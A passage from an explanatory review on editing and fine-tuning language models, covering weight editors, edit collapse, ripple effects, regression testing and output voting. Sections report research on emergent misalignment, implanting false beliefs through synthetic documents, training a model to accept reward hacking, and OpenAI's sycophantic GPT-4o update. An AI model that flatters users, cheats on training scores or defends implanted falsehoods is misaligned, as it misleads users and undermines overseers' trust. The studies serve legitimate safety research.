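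The table shows the zsRE results. Each cell gives success on edited prompts, success on paraphrases and general ability, in per cent. RLEdit trains an auxiliary network to predict weight changes, and UltraEdit calculates them with linear algebra.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (general ability only) | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
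| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 19.8 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

LocFT-BF had the highest success on edited prompts in all nine combinations of model and dataset, averaging 33.7 points above the next-best method. It reduced general ability by at most about 3 points. It also generalised best in six combinations, but on CounterFact with Qwen it answered only 11.8% of altered prompts correctly, against 40.9% for MEMIT. MEMIT trains with random text before each prompt, and CounterFact's altered prompts also begin with irrelevant text. When Yang, Tang and colleagues augmented LocFT-BF's training data in the same way, its result rose to 44.9%.

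LocFT-BF's developers ran this comparison, and some of their choices favoured their method. They selected its layers using zsRE facts and three of the five general-ability tests later used for scoring. For the other editors, they tuned the batch size but kept the other original settings, and those settings may have suited some models poorly. This could partly explain AlphaEdit's near-total failure on Mistral and Qwen. Still, such choices are unlikely to explain an average gap of 33.7 points, and LocFT-BF also worked with layers chosen by a simple rule. In Qwen2.5 72B, it made 100,000 edits with 99.8% success on the edited prompts and 57.6% on paraphrases, while general ability fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

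LocFT-BF needs access to earlier edits when new ones arrive. If a developer must apply each correction immediately, Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest adding it to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again. At their measured 0.27 seconds per fact on Llama 3, fine-tuning on 3,000 facts takes about 14 minutes. That is fast enough for a daily update but slow for one urgent correction, for which ROME or MEMIT may be more convenient.

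The result supports fine-tuning, but not fine-tuning every weight. LocFT-BF usually changes one matrix, whereas MEMIT changes matrices in several layers. When Yang, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the models learned the new facts even better but lost much of their general ability. Their training data did not include facts the models should keep, which may have caused some of this loss. Gangadhar and Stratos included such facts when they trained all the weights of GPT-2 XL. Their model scored 86.9 on CounterFact, compared with 85.4 with LoRA and 71.5 with MEMIT, but they did not measure general ability.

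Researchers continued to develop weight editors in 2026. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) calls locating and then editing weights a major paradigm for changing facts. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes "vanilla" fine-tuning as unsuitable because it often affects unrelated knowledge. Gangadhar and Stratos' results support that judgement when the model is trained on the new facts alone, but not when the training data also includes facts the model should keep. LocFT-BF's results show that the new facts alone can be enough if fine-tuning makes repeated passes over them and updates a suitable layer.

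### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen from the average results of causal tracing. If a fact is stored in particular layers, editing those layers should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

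For each fact, they compared the tracing result at a layer with ROME's success in editing that layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well for facts that seemed to be stored there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

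ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with measures whose scores were further from the maximum, including success on paraphrases and preservation of neighbouring facts. The pattern also held for another model, another dataset and other ways of changing the weights, including fine-tuning. Even when the task was to erase a fact or make the model more confident of it, tracing hardly helped to predict success.

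Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so an edit in one layer can override information from another. If this is right, a successful edit does not prove that the method found where the fact was originally stored, just as RepTran's repairs did not prove that it had found the faulty weights.

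Later fine-tuning experiments also indicate that a new fact can be stored almost anywhere in a model. Yang, Tang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama 3, five in each of its 32 layers, and nearly all gave almost perfect success on the edited prompts. Location mattered more for other results, as early layers tended to generalise best and later ones did less damage to general ability. Gangadhar and Stratos improved their CounterFact score on GPT-J from 86.5 to 91.1 by training only layers 3 to 5, which MEMIT also edits. They did not try other groups of layers with the same data, so the gain may have come from changing fewer layers rather than from the choice of those three.

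Hase and colleagues still see some value in localisation. Causal tracing helped identify the feed-forward modules, and the last word fragment of the subject's name, as useful places to intervene. ROME works better on average at that fragment than at others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar location in models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Edits there worked for answers of one word fragment, but a good location was not enough to keep them as reliable for longer answers.

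Localisation may be more useful for other tasks. Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts on two models with at most 6 billion weights, and warn that other kinds of knowledge could behave differently. Localisation mattered for the backdoors that CARE removed and for the damaged Qwen model, where the fault had a concentrated cause that the repair had to remove or suppress. An edit that changes a fact only has to override the old one, which it can do from many places in the model.

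## Side effects and durability of changes to language models

A single weight edit usually does little visible harm to the rest of a language model, but a long series of edits can make the model useless. Fine-tuning also has side effects, and later training can undo either kind of change.

### How many edits a model survives

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, put the limit at a few hundred successive edits for ROME and MEMIT and about 3,000 for AlphaEdit. This limit depends on how developers group the edits. AlphaEdit's 3,000 came in batches of 100, so the weights changed only 30 times. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made one edit at a time to Llama 3 8B, neither MEMIT nor AlphaEdit worked much beyond 2,000 edits. The model lost both the edited facts and ordinary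 abilities, such as telling a positive review from a negative one.

Before a model fails, the norms of its edited matrices grow. A matrix's *norm* is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Gupta and colleagues found that repeated edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT raised the norm to more than ten times its original value, while AlphaEdit doubled it. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports growth under all four editing methods it tested on GPT-2 XL, while the norms of the unedited layers stayed the same.

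Larger weights in the edited layer help an edit succeed because that layer can then override the others. But they also mask information from the other layers that the model needs for other tasks.

Editors also raise the probability of each new fact more than necessary. Llama 3 8B gave facts from its ordinary training an average probability of 49%, but gave edited facts 75% to 99%, depending on the editor. Gupta and colleagues therefore stopped optimising a fact once it became the most probable answer. After 10,000 edits with AlphaEdit, this raised efficacy from 72.7% to 88.4%. Their full method, ENCORE, also penalises growth of the norm, and they report that it made 10,000 edits without reducing performance on six language tasks.

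#### Why the weights keep growing

Liu and colleagues derived limits on how large the weights can become after $t$ edits. Their three cases are

$$\lVert W_t \rVert \le \lVert W_0 \rVert + a\,t, \qquad \lVert W_t \rVert \le \lVert W_0 \rVert + b\,(1+\log t), \qquad \lVert W_t \rVert \le \lVert W_0 \rVert + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The first limit applies to an editor like basic MEMIT, which calculates each update as if no edits had come before. The second applies when the editor also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does. The $t$-th update can then add at most $b/t$, and the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{t}$ grows slowly, reaching only about 9.8 after 10,000 edits. The third applies to Liu and colleagues' own method, which corrects the weights at every step to match what a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced.

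These limits assume that the keys and errors stay bounded, but both can grow with the weights once a model begins to fail. In one test, a version of MEMIT that protected earlier edits worked well until about 6,000 edits. The norm of the edited weights then rose rapidly, and accuracy fell sharply.

After 10,000 single edits with the batch-matching method, Qwen3 8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of its CounterFact edits. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after 1,000 edits. However, locality was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. By this measure, the first 1,000 edits had already changed most of the model's answers to unrelated prompts, so a method can avoid collapse without keeping its changes local.

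#### Interference between keys

In the two-weight example from the previous section, writing a new value for key (1, 1) shifted the value for key (1, 0) from 1 to 1.2. In general, a ROME edit shifts the value for another key $k$ by

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$$

The shift is zero only if the two keys do not overlap, as measured by this product. A matrix whose keys have $d$ components can store at most $d$ keys with no overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) reports overlap in all the language models it examined and gives it as the fundamental reason long series of edits fail.

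Two edits overlap most when they concern the same subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that the first edit in a series survived much less well when the last edit shared its subject. This is expected from ROME's design, because the key represents the subject and not the relation. Two facts about one person therefore have nearly the same key, and the second edit changes the value that the first one wrote.

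*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) cites a finding that ROME's use of two different types of key vector also contributes to collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links collapse to the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most. General ability depends heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting them preserved much of the model's ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. These accounts are compatible, since an edit that overlaps with many keys will probably also disturb these directions.

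#### Changes that ordinary tests miss

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared the free-form answers of a ROME-edited model with those of the original. Yes-or-no questions about the model's attitudes showed almost no difference, but in longer answers the edited model often drifted to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, which matched the subject matter of the edits. It was also more likely to justify harm or deception. These results come from one set of edits, but the edits were to ordinary facts, so weight edits may also affect a model's conduct. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) tested points close to the edited subject in the model's internal representation and likewise found drift that tests based on written prompts miss.

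### Whether related facts change too

When a fact changes, some other facts should change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. Suppose an edit gives Ben a sister called Ana. The benchmark's categories would then cover questions like these:

| Category | Example | Should the answer change? |
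|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Ana's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality (two steps) | Where does Ben's sister work? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The same question, using Ben's nickname | Yes |
| Preservation | Who are Ben's other sisters? | No |
| Relation specificity | Where was Ben born? | No |

Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on the two-step questions, and that performance falls as the number of steps increases. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the hardest category.

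The way ROME stores facts explains part of this failure. It writes the new sister at Ben's key, but a question about Ana's siblings uses Ana's key, which the edit hardly touches. Locality is also low after many edits, so weight edits can fail to carry over to related facts and still change unrelated ones.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of its training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

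The experiment shows how far the effects of fine-tuning can spread, but its training data was deliberately harmful, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a developer fine-tunes on careful corrections. The headline rate also depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it was about 20% on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

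Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking each to complete 240 sentences. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, which separates the effect of the bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one run.

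Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets, only one of which contained insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and excluded questions from the same domain as the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after it, the score is

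$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. The top score may partly reflect lost ability, since Ministral also did worse on tests of capability.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. These results may not conflict, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion. Domingues and colleagues' models fine-tuned on insecure code also scored 0.00 on the original eight questions but showed more discrimination, so a test with few questions can miss a real change.

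The control models provide the most useful result for repair. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. But keeping the update small does not reliably prevent it, since Domingues and colleagues cite cases in which a single rank-one addition to the weights caused it.

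#### Stopping earlier

In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned outside that task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided significant misalignment, and the model had still learned at least 90% of the task. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. The learning rate and stopping point also made a large difference in the repair of image classifiers.

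Early stopping does not always prevent misalignment. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 models in the test became misaligned before learning 90% of the task. Some of the test questions were about harm and safety, so they were much closer to the training data. Hostile prompts also brought misalignment back in one model that had seemed safe after early stopping. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar problem with three other remedies, which reduced misalignment but left some that appeared in particular contexts.

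### How much fine-tuning forgets

Training on harmless data can still make a model worse at tasks it learned earlier. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this in BERT-base, a small text model, by training it on several tasks in turn. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But final accuracy across the tasks was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%), presumably because the fully fine-tuned model had learned each task better in the first place.

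LoRA limits the form of an update, but the update still affects every input to the layer. *Sparse memory fine-tuning* instead gives the model a large table of memory entries and updates only those that the new examples use most. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), the table had a million entries, and each word fragment used 32 per lookup. The model learned new facts about as well as with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and its performance on tests of general questions and school mathematics fell much less.

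A reimplementation had less favourable results. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to Qwen2.5 0.5B and trained it on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, while two measures of forgetting stayed within about one point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised accuracy more but clearly worsened both measures. Restricting the update reduced forgetting in all three studies, but in two of them it also reduced what the model learned.

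### Whether edits survive later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether the edits survive. The table shows the success rate of 10,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
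|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.6% | 67–68% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 89.8% | 24–50% | 74.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 62.6% | 20–21% | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 62.3% | 26–27% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 48.6% | 48–49% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.3% | 45–46% | 24.4% |

Edits varied widely in how well they survived fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning left MEMIT's edits to GPT-J mostly intact but erased most of its edits to Llama 2. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's, although LoRA fine-tuning damaged MEMIT's edits more on GPT-2 XL.

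When fine-tuning erases AlphaEdit's edits, changes in other layers are a more likely cause than changes to the edited matrix itself. They alter the keys that reach that matrix and the way later layers use its output. Consistent with this, fine-tuning only the unedited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning all layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the edits are fragile because they lie in directions that ordinary text barely uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising the loss. This explanation is incomplete because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along directions that the training inputs use, and should therefore mostly leave AlphaEdit's directions alone.

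*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than facts from a model's original training. GPT-2 XL kept about 80% of its original facts after each of four fine-tuning tasks. Neither study measured how long facts added by fine-tuning last, so they do not show that weight edits are less durable than fine-tuned corrections. The fragility of edits is useful for removing malicious ones. Cheng and colleagues erased many edits by fine-tuning only the edited layers, with a modest loss of performance on the new task.

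### Teaching a belief with synthetic documents

An edited model may repeat a new fact without using it anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply three methods implant a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit and *synthetic document fine-tuning*. The last method trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. For each fact, the study used 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

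They chose 24 facts that ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They ran three groups of tests:

- *Generality*: does the model use the fact in tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs?
- *Robustness*: does it keep to the fact when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
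- *Internal representation*: does the model's internal activity for the fact resemble its activity for true statements?

Prompting and synthetic documents both passed the generality tests for most inserted facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the inserted fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Even with more reasoning, Qwen3 32B, trained on documents in the same way, abandoned the inserted fact in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. The changes were less robust for obvious falsehoods. For example, one model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

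For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements using the model's internal activity. After prompting or document training, the probe classified most implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 true and 20 false facts implanted, identified most of the false ones. It missed only the most plausible, including all those about events after the model's original training. The stricter probe may have responded to the style of the training documents, which used words of surprise unusually often, so its results do not prove that the model rejects the false facts.

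#### What made the difference

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence facts. Giving it more versions of each sentence did not help. The documents also contained about 20 million tokens per fact, far more information than a list of edits.

Their further tests suggest that the variety of the data mattered more than the number of weights changed. Fine-tuning on 40,000 paraphrases of one description worked about as well on direct questions but much less well when the model had to apply the fact elsewhere. A rank-one update could implant a fact firmly after ten training passes through the documents. Gangadhar and Stratos likewise found that fine-tuning improved greatly when they added more kinds of examples.

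A related method trains a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists. According to *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), this works better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandons those facts under pressure more easily than after standard document training.

#### Beliefs that appear too often or have the wrong effect

Document training can also make a model bring up the new fact where it is irrelevant. One model trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing ordinary web pages into the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a marker, so that the model learned to raise the subject mainly when the marker was present.

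They found that these precautions hardly weakened the belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), however, reports that with the precautions in place, models stated the new belief when asked but often failed to use it in tasks. Dropping both precautions made the belief more available. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that brings up the fact too often and one that fails to use it when needed.

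Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief would shape what a model learned later. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented *reward hacking*, or cheating for a high training score, as acceptable. The model adopted this view in tests based on those of Slocum and colleagues. Jose and Stastny then rewarded the model for cheating on programming problems, hoping that it would learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways.

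The documents increased misalignment, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in the runs that used them and 0.25 to 0.36 in those that did not. Telling the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment. Documents could steer later learning when they linked cheating to an ethical view the model had not connected with it before, but they failed when they had to replace an existing association, as a repair usually must.

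### When a change should spread

When a developer corrects a model's belief, the change should carry over to every task that depends on it. A model that has learned a new oven temperature should use it in recipes, code and cost estimates, or its answers will be inconsistent. Fine-tuning on varied documents suits this kind of correction better than a ROME edit does. If the target is a single output, such as an offensive reply to one phrase, any wider change is damage. A weight edit may be enough in that case, provided that tests confirm it did not change other answers.

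Standard locality scores cannot show which method is better. If the test set includes a consequence of the new fact, a model that correctly updates its answer scores lower. RippleEdits avoids this by specifying which answers should change and which should stay the same. Before changing any weights, a developer can do the same for a particular repair by listing the questions whose answers should change and those whose answers should not, with free-form questions on unrelated subjects in the second list.

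## What practitioners report, and how broken behaviour is limited in use

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 deep-learning developers from a range of fields. It identifies difficulties including collecting test data, differences between a model's behaviour in tests and in live use, and *regression faults*, errors that a new version makes but the old one did not.

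In their later comparison of sixteen repair methods, You and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that industry has not adopted published repair methods, and give two reasons. Developers doubt the evaluations, because researchers tested their methods on different datasets and sometimes let test data leak into the repair. They also fear that a method built to correct errors will harm robustness, fairness or behaviour that users already rely on. Both concerns apply to weight editing and retraining. Interviews with 22 people can show that these worries exist, but not how common they are or whether a method would have worked for the developers who avoided it.

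### How developers update models

Nakagawa and colleagues, most of whom work at Fujitsu, write that fixing a deployed network usually means retraining it. For example, one interviewee in Zohra and Johnson's *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) had a model that did badly on names associated with a certain ethnicity, so they found more datasets with such names and retrained it. Other interviewees traced most failures to badly formatted input, which no change to the weights would fix. Two interviewees doubted that a single tool could handle testing, debugging and repair, because each added function brings assumptions that may later fail.

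None of the fixes Zohra and Johnson report was a weight edit. However, they had interviewed only four people by publication, although 228 had answered their recruitment survey. All four were academic researchers, and only one had industry experience. Four interviews are far too few to show how rare weight editing is.

Fujitsu's customers often expect that updating a network, like updating software, will not break anything that worked before. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish users who require only that overall accuracy does not fall from those who require that no correct answer in the repaired class becomes wrong.

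In their trial on car images, the second demand was much harder to meet. They could not use the full NeuRecover method because nobody had recorded the network's training history. With the simplified version, they repaired errors on partly hidden cars without lowering overall accuracy, but could not avoid breaking some individual answers. For front and rear views they met both demands, but made very few repairs. They see no way to guarantee the same on unseen images, though they think customers may still value assurance that known problems stay fixed.

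### Why a new error can cost more than an old one

People who work with a model learn where it fails. A doctor who knows a diagnostic model's weak spots can check its answers there, but has little reason to check the kind of case it has always got right. In *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems*, Li, Fan and Liu (2025) warn that users may abandon a product if a "new and improved" model makes errors the old one did not.

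Other software also comes to depend on how a model behaves. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that uses a text-recognition model to read receipts. To catch fraud, the department keeps a list of fake company names such as "Nlke", with a lowercase L in place of the i. The list works only if the model can tell the two letters apart.

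Srivastava and colleagues simulated an update to such a model. They trained the old version on a small, clean set of characters and the new one on five times as much data, in which they had swapped 25% of the labels between i and l and between o and 0. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but the new model misread 11% of the characters that the old one had read correctly, and about 29% of its errors were new. Accuracy on the lowercase L fell from 77% to 17%. If one misread character is enough for a word to get past the list, the chance of missing "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Accuracy on the capital Z also fell, from 79% to 21%, although none of the swapped labels involved it.

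These numbers illustrate the mechanism better than they measure its harm, because a list that missed more than half of the "Nlke" receipts would have been of little use even before the update. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that a drop in compatibility may not matter in practice, because test sets can contain inputs that users rarely send. When the stakes are low, a developer may reasonably accept some new errors in exchange for higher accuracy.

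### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

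The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The model generally did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead, completing the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised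 to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measured results look good.

The case shows that a broad update can change behaviour nobody meant to change, and that good average results can hide the change. It provides little evidence about whether weight editing is safer, because the update aimed at general improvement rather than the repair of specified failures, and OpenAI did not compare it with a smaller change. The reward signals may have mattered more than the number of weights that training could alter. Narrow edits can also have wide effects. In one case, a series of ROME edits to ordinary facts changed the political leaning of a model's output.

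### Testing before and after release

A *regression test* runs the old and the repaired network on the same inputs and lists every answer that went from right to wrong. It works for any repair, because it needs only the two networks' outputs.

Comparing average accuracy, even for each class, is a poor substitute for reading the newly broken answers. Srivastava and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then updated it with data in which they had flipped some of the labels on comedy reviews. When they flipped between 40% and 47% of those labels, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the newly broken answers, compared with 20% when they flipped none. A developer who read the broken answers would probably notice this pattern even without planning to check comedies.

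If a repair breaks none of $n$ randomly chosen inputs that the old network got right, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true break rate is below about $3/n$. That limit is 1.5% for 200 inputs and 0.06% for 5,000. A network that makes a million correct decisions a day could pass the larger test and still make 600 new errors daily. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in live use, which the interviewed developers described as a difficulty.

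For this reason, testing usually continues after release. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers and described how teams repeatedly evaluate models over several stages of deployment, then monitor them for drops in performance. A staged release limits how many people encounter a new error, but the team can detect only the problems it measures, as the GPT-4o case shows. Keeping the old weights lets the team quickly restore the previous version, but this also brings back the original errors.

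### Penalising new errors during the repair

Developers can also discourage new errors while they change the weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested a loss that Bansal and colleagues had proposed:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}[h_1(x) = y] \cdot L$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss on an example $x$ with label $y$, and $h_1$ is the old model. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda_c = 1$, examples that the old model got right count double. This resembles replay, but with extra weight on the answers worth preserving. The same loss works for fine-tuning all the weights or for gradient descent on a selected few.

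Srivastava and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 after swapping some labels between cars and trucks. It improved both accuracy and compatibility, but accuracy on cars and trucks often remained below overall accuracy and never matched that of a model trained on clean labels. A likely reason is that the penalty relies on the labels. If a car has the label "truck", the old model's answer of "car" counts as wrong, so the loss does not protect it.

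Li and colleagues report that their method of suppressing regressions during an update lowered the regression rate from 1.53% to 0.69%.

Search-based weight editors such as Arachne already build this preference into their fitness functions. Nakagawa and colleagues scored each candidate patch partly by

$$\frac{n_{\text{fixed}}}{|I_{\text{neg}}|} + \alpha\, \frac{n_{\text{kept}}}{|I_{\text{pos}}|}$$

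where the first fraction is the share of failing inputs that the patch corrects and the second is the share of sampled correct inputs that it preserves. Raising $\alpha$ from 4 to 6 reduced the number of broken answers, but also the number of repairs. In the strictest setting, a patch that broke any sampled input scored zero.

Surprisingly, doubling the sample of correct inputs from 500 to 1,000 led to more broken answers. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest this is because each broken input then lowers a patch's score by half as much. This explanation is incomplete, because a patch that breaks 1% of correct inputs would on average break twice as many in the larger sample, so its score would fall by the same amount. They ran each setting only ten times, so chance may have played a part.

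They also note that the function gives all repairs equal weight, so the search is biased towards easy or common cases. A developer who cares more about a rare but dangerous error would have to give it a larger weight.

### Letting the old network vote

A developer can run the old network alongside the repaired one and combine their outputs. *Soft voting* averages the probabilities that the two networks give to each label. Suppose the correct label is A. The old network gives A 70% and B 30%, and the repaired one gives A 40% and B 60%. The averages are 55% for A and 45% for B, so the combined system still chooses A and avoids the new error introduced by the repair. *Hard voting* takes each network's top label and, if the two differ, uses the one from the more confident network.

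Voting can also cancel the repair, especially when the old network was confidently wrong. Under soft voting, if the old network gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, the repaired one needs about 99% confidence in the right answer to overrule it.

*Uncertainty alignment* tries to make the two networks' confidence comparable before choosing between them. With labelled data, developers can use *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

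$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

For two labels with scores of 4 and 1, the first gets a probability of 95% at $T=1$ and 82% at $T=2$. Developers choose $T$ so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Without labelled data, they can estimate a network's uncertainty by adding noise to the input or randomly switching off neurons (*dropout*) and measuring how much the output varies.

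You and colleagues tested five such methods after repair: soft voting, hard voting, and uncertainty alignment by temperature scaling, input noise and dropout. They used five repaired networks, one for each dataset in their comparison, covering all three families of repair. They give detailed results only for the face classifier that Apricot repaired, and say that the other four showed similar trends. On that network, combining the old and repaired versions reduced the negative flip rate, the gap between groups and the attack success rate, while accuracy stayed fairly high.

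This evidence is encouraging but limited. Apricot had broken only about 38 of 1,976 answers on the face classifier, so there was little damage to undo. You et al. discuss accuracy and side effects, but not how many of Apricot's corrections survived the combination. Losing those corrections is the main risk of letting the old network influence the output. They acknowledge that such methods treat symptoms, not causes.

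Running two networks also roughly doubles the computation, and estimating uncertainty with noise or dropout takes further runs. Voting does not suit some repairs. If the old network contains a backdoor, its confident answer to a triggered input may override the repaired network's. A provable repair loses its guarantee, since the proof covers only the repaired network, not the combination.

### Predicting what a repair will break

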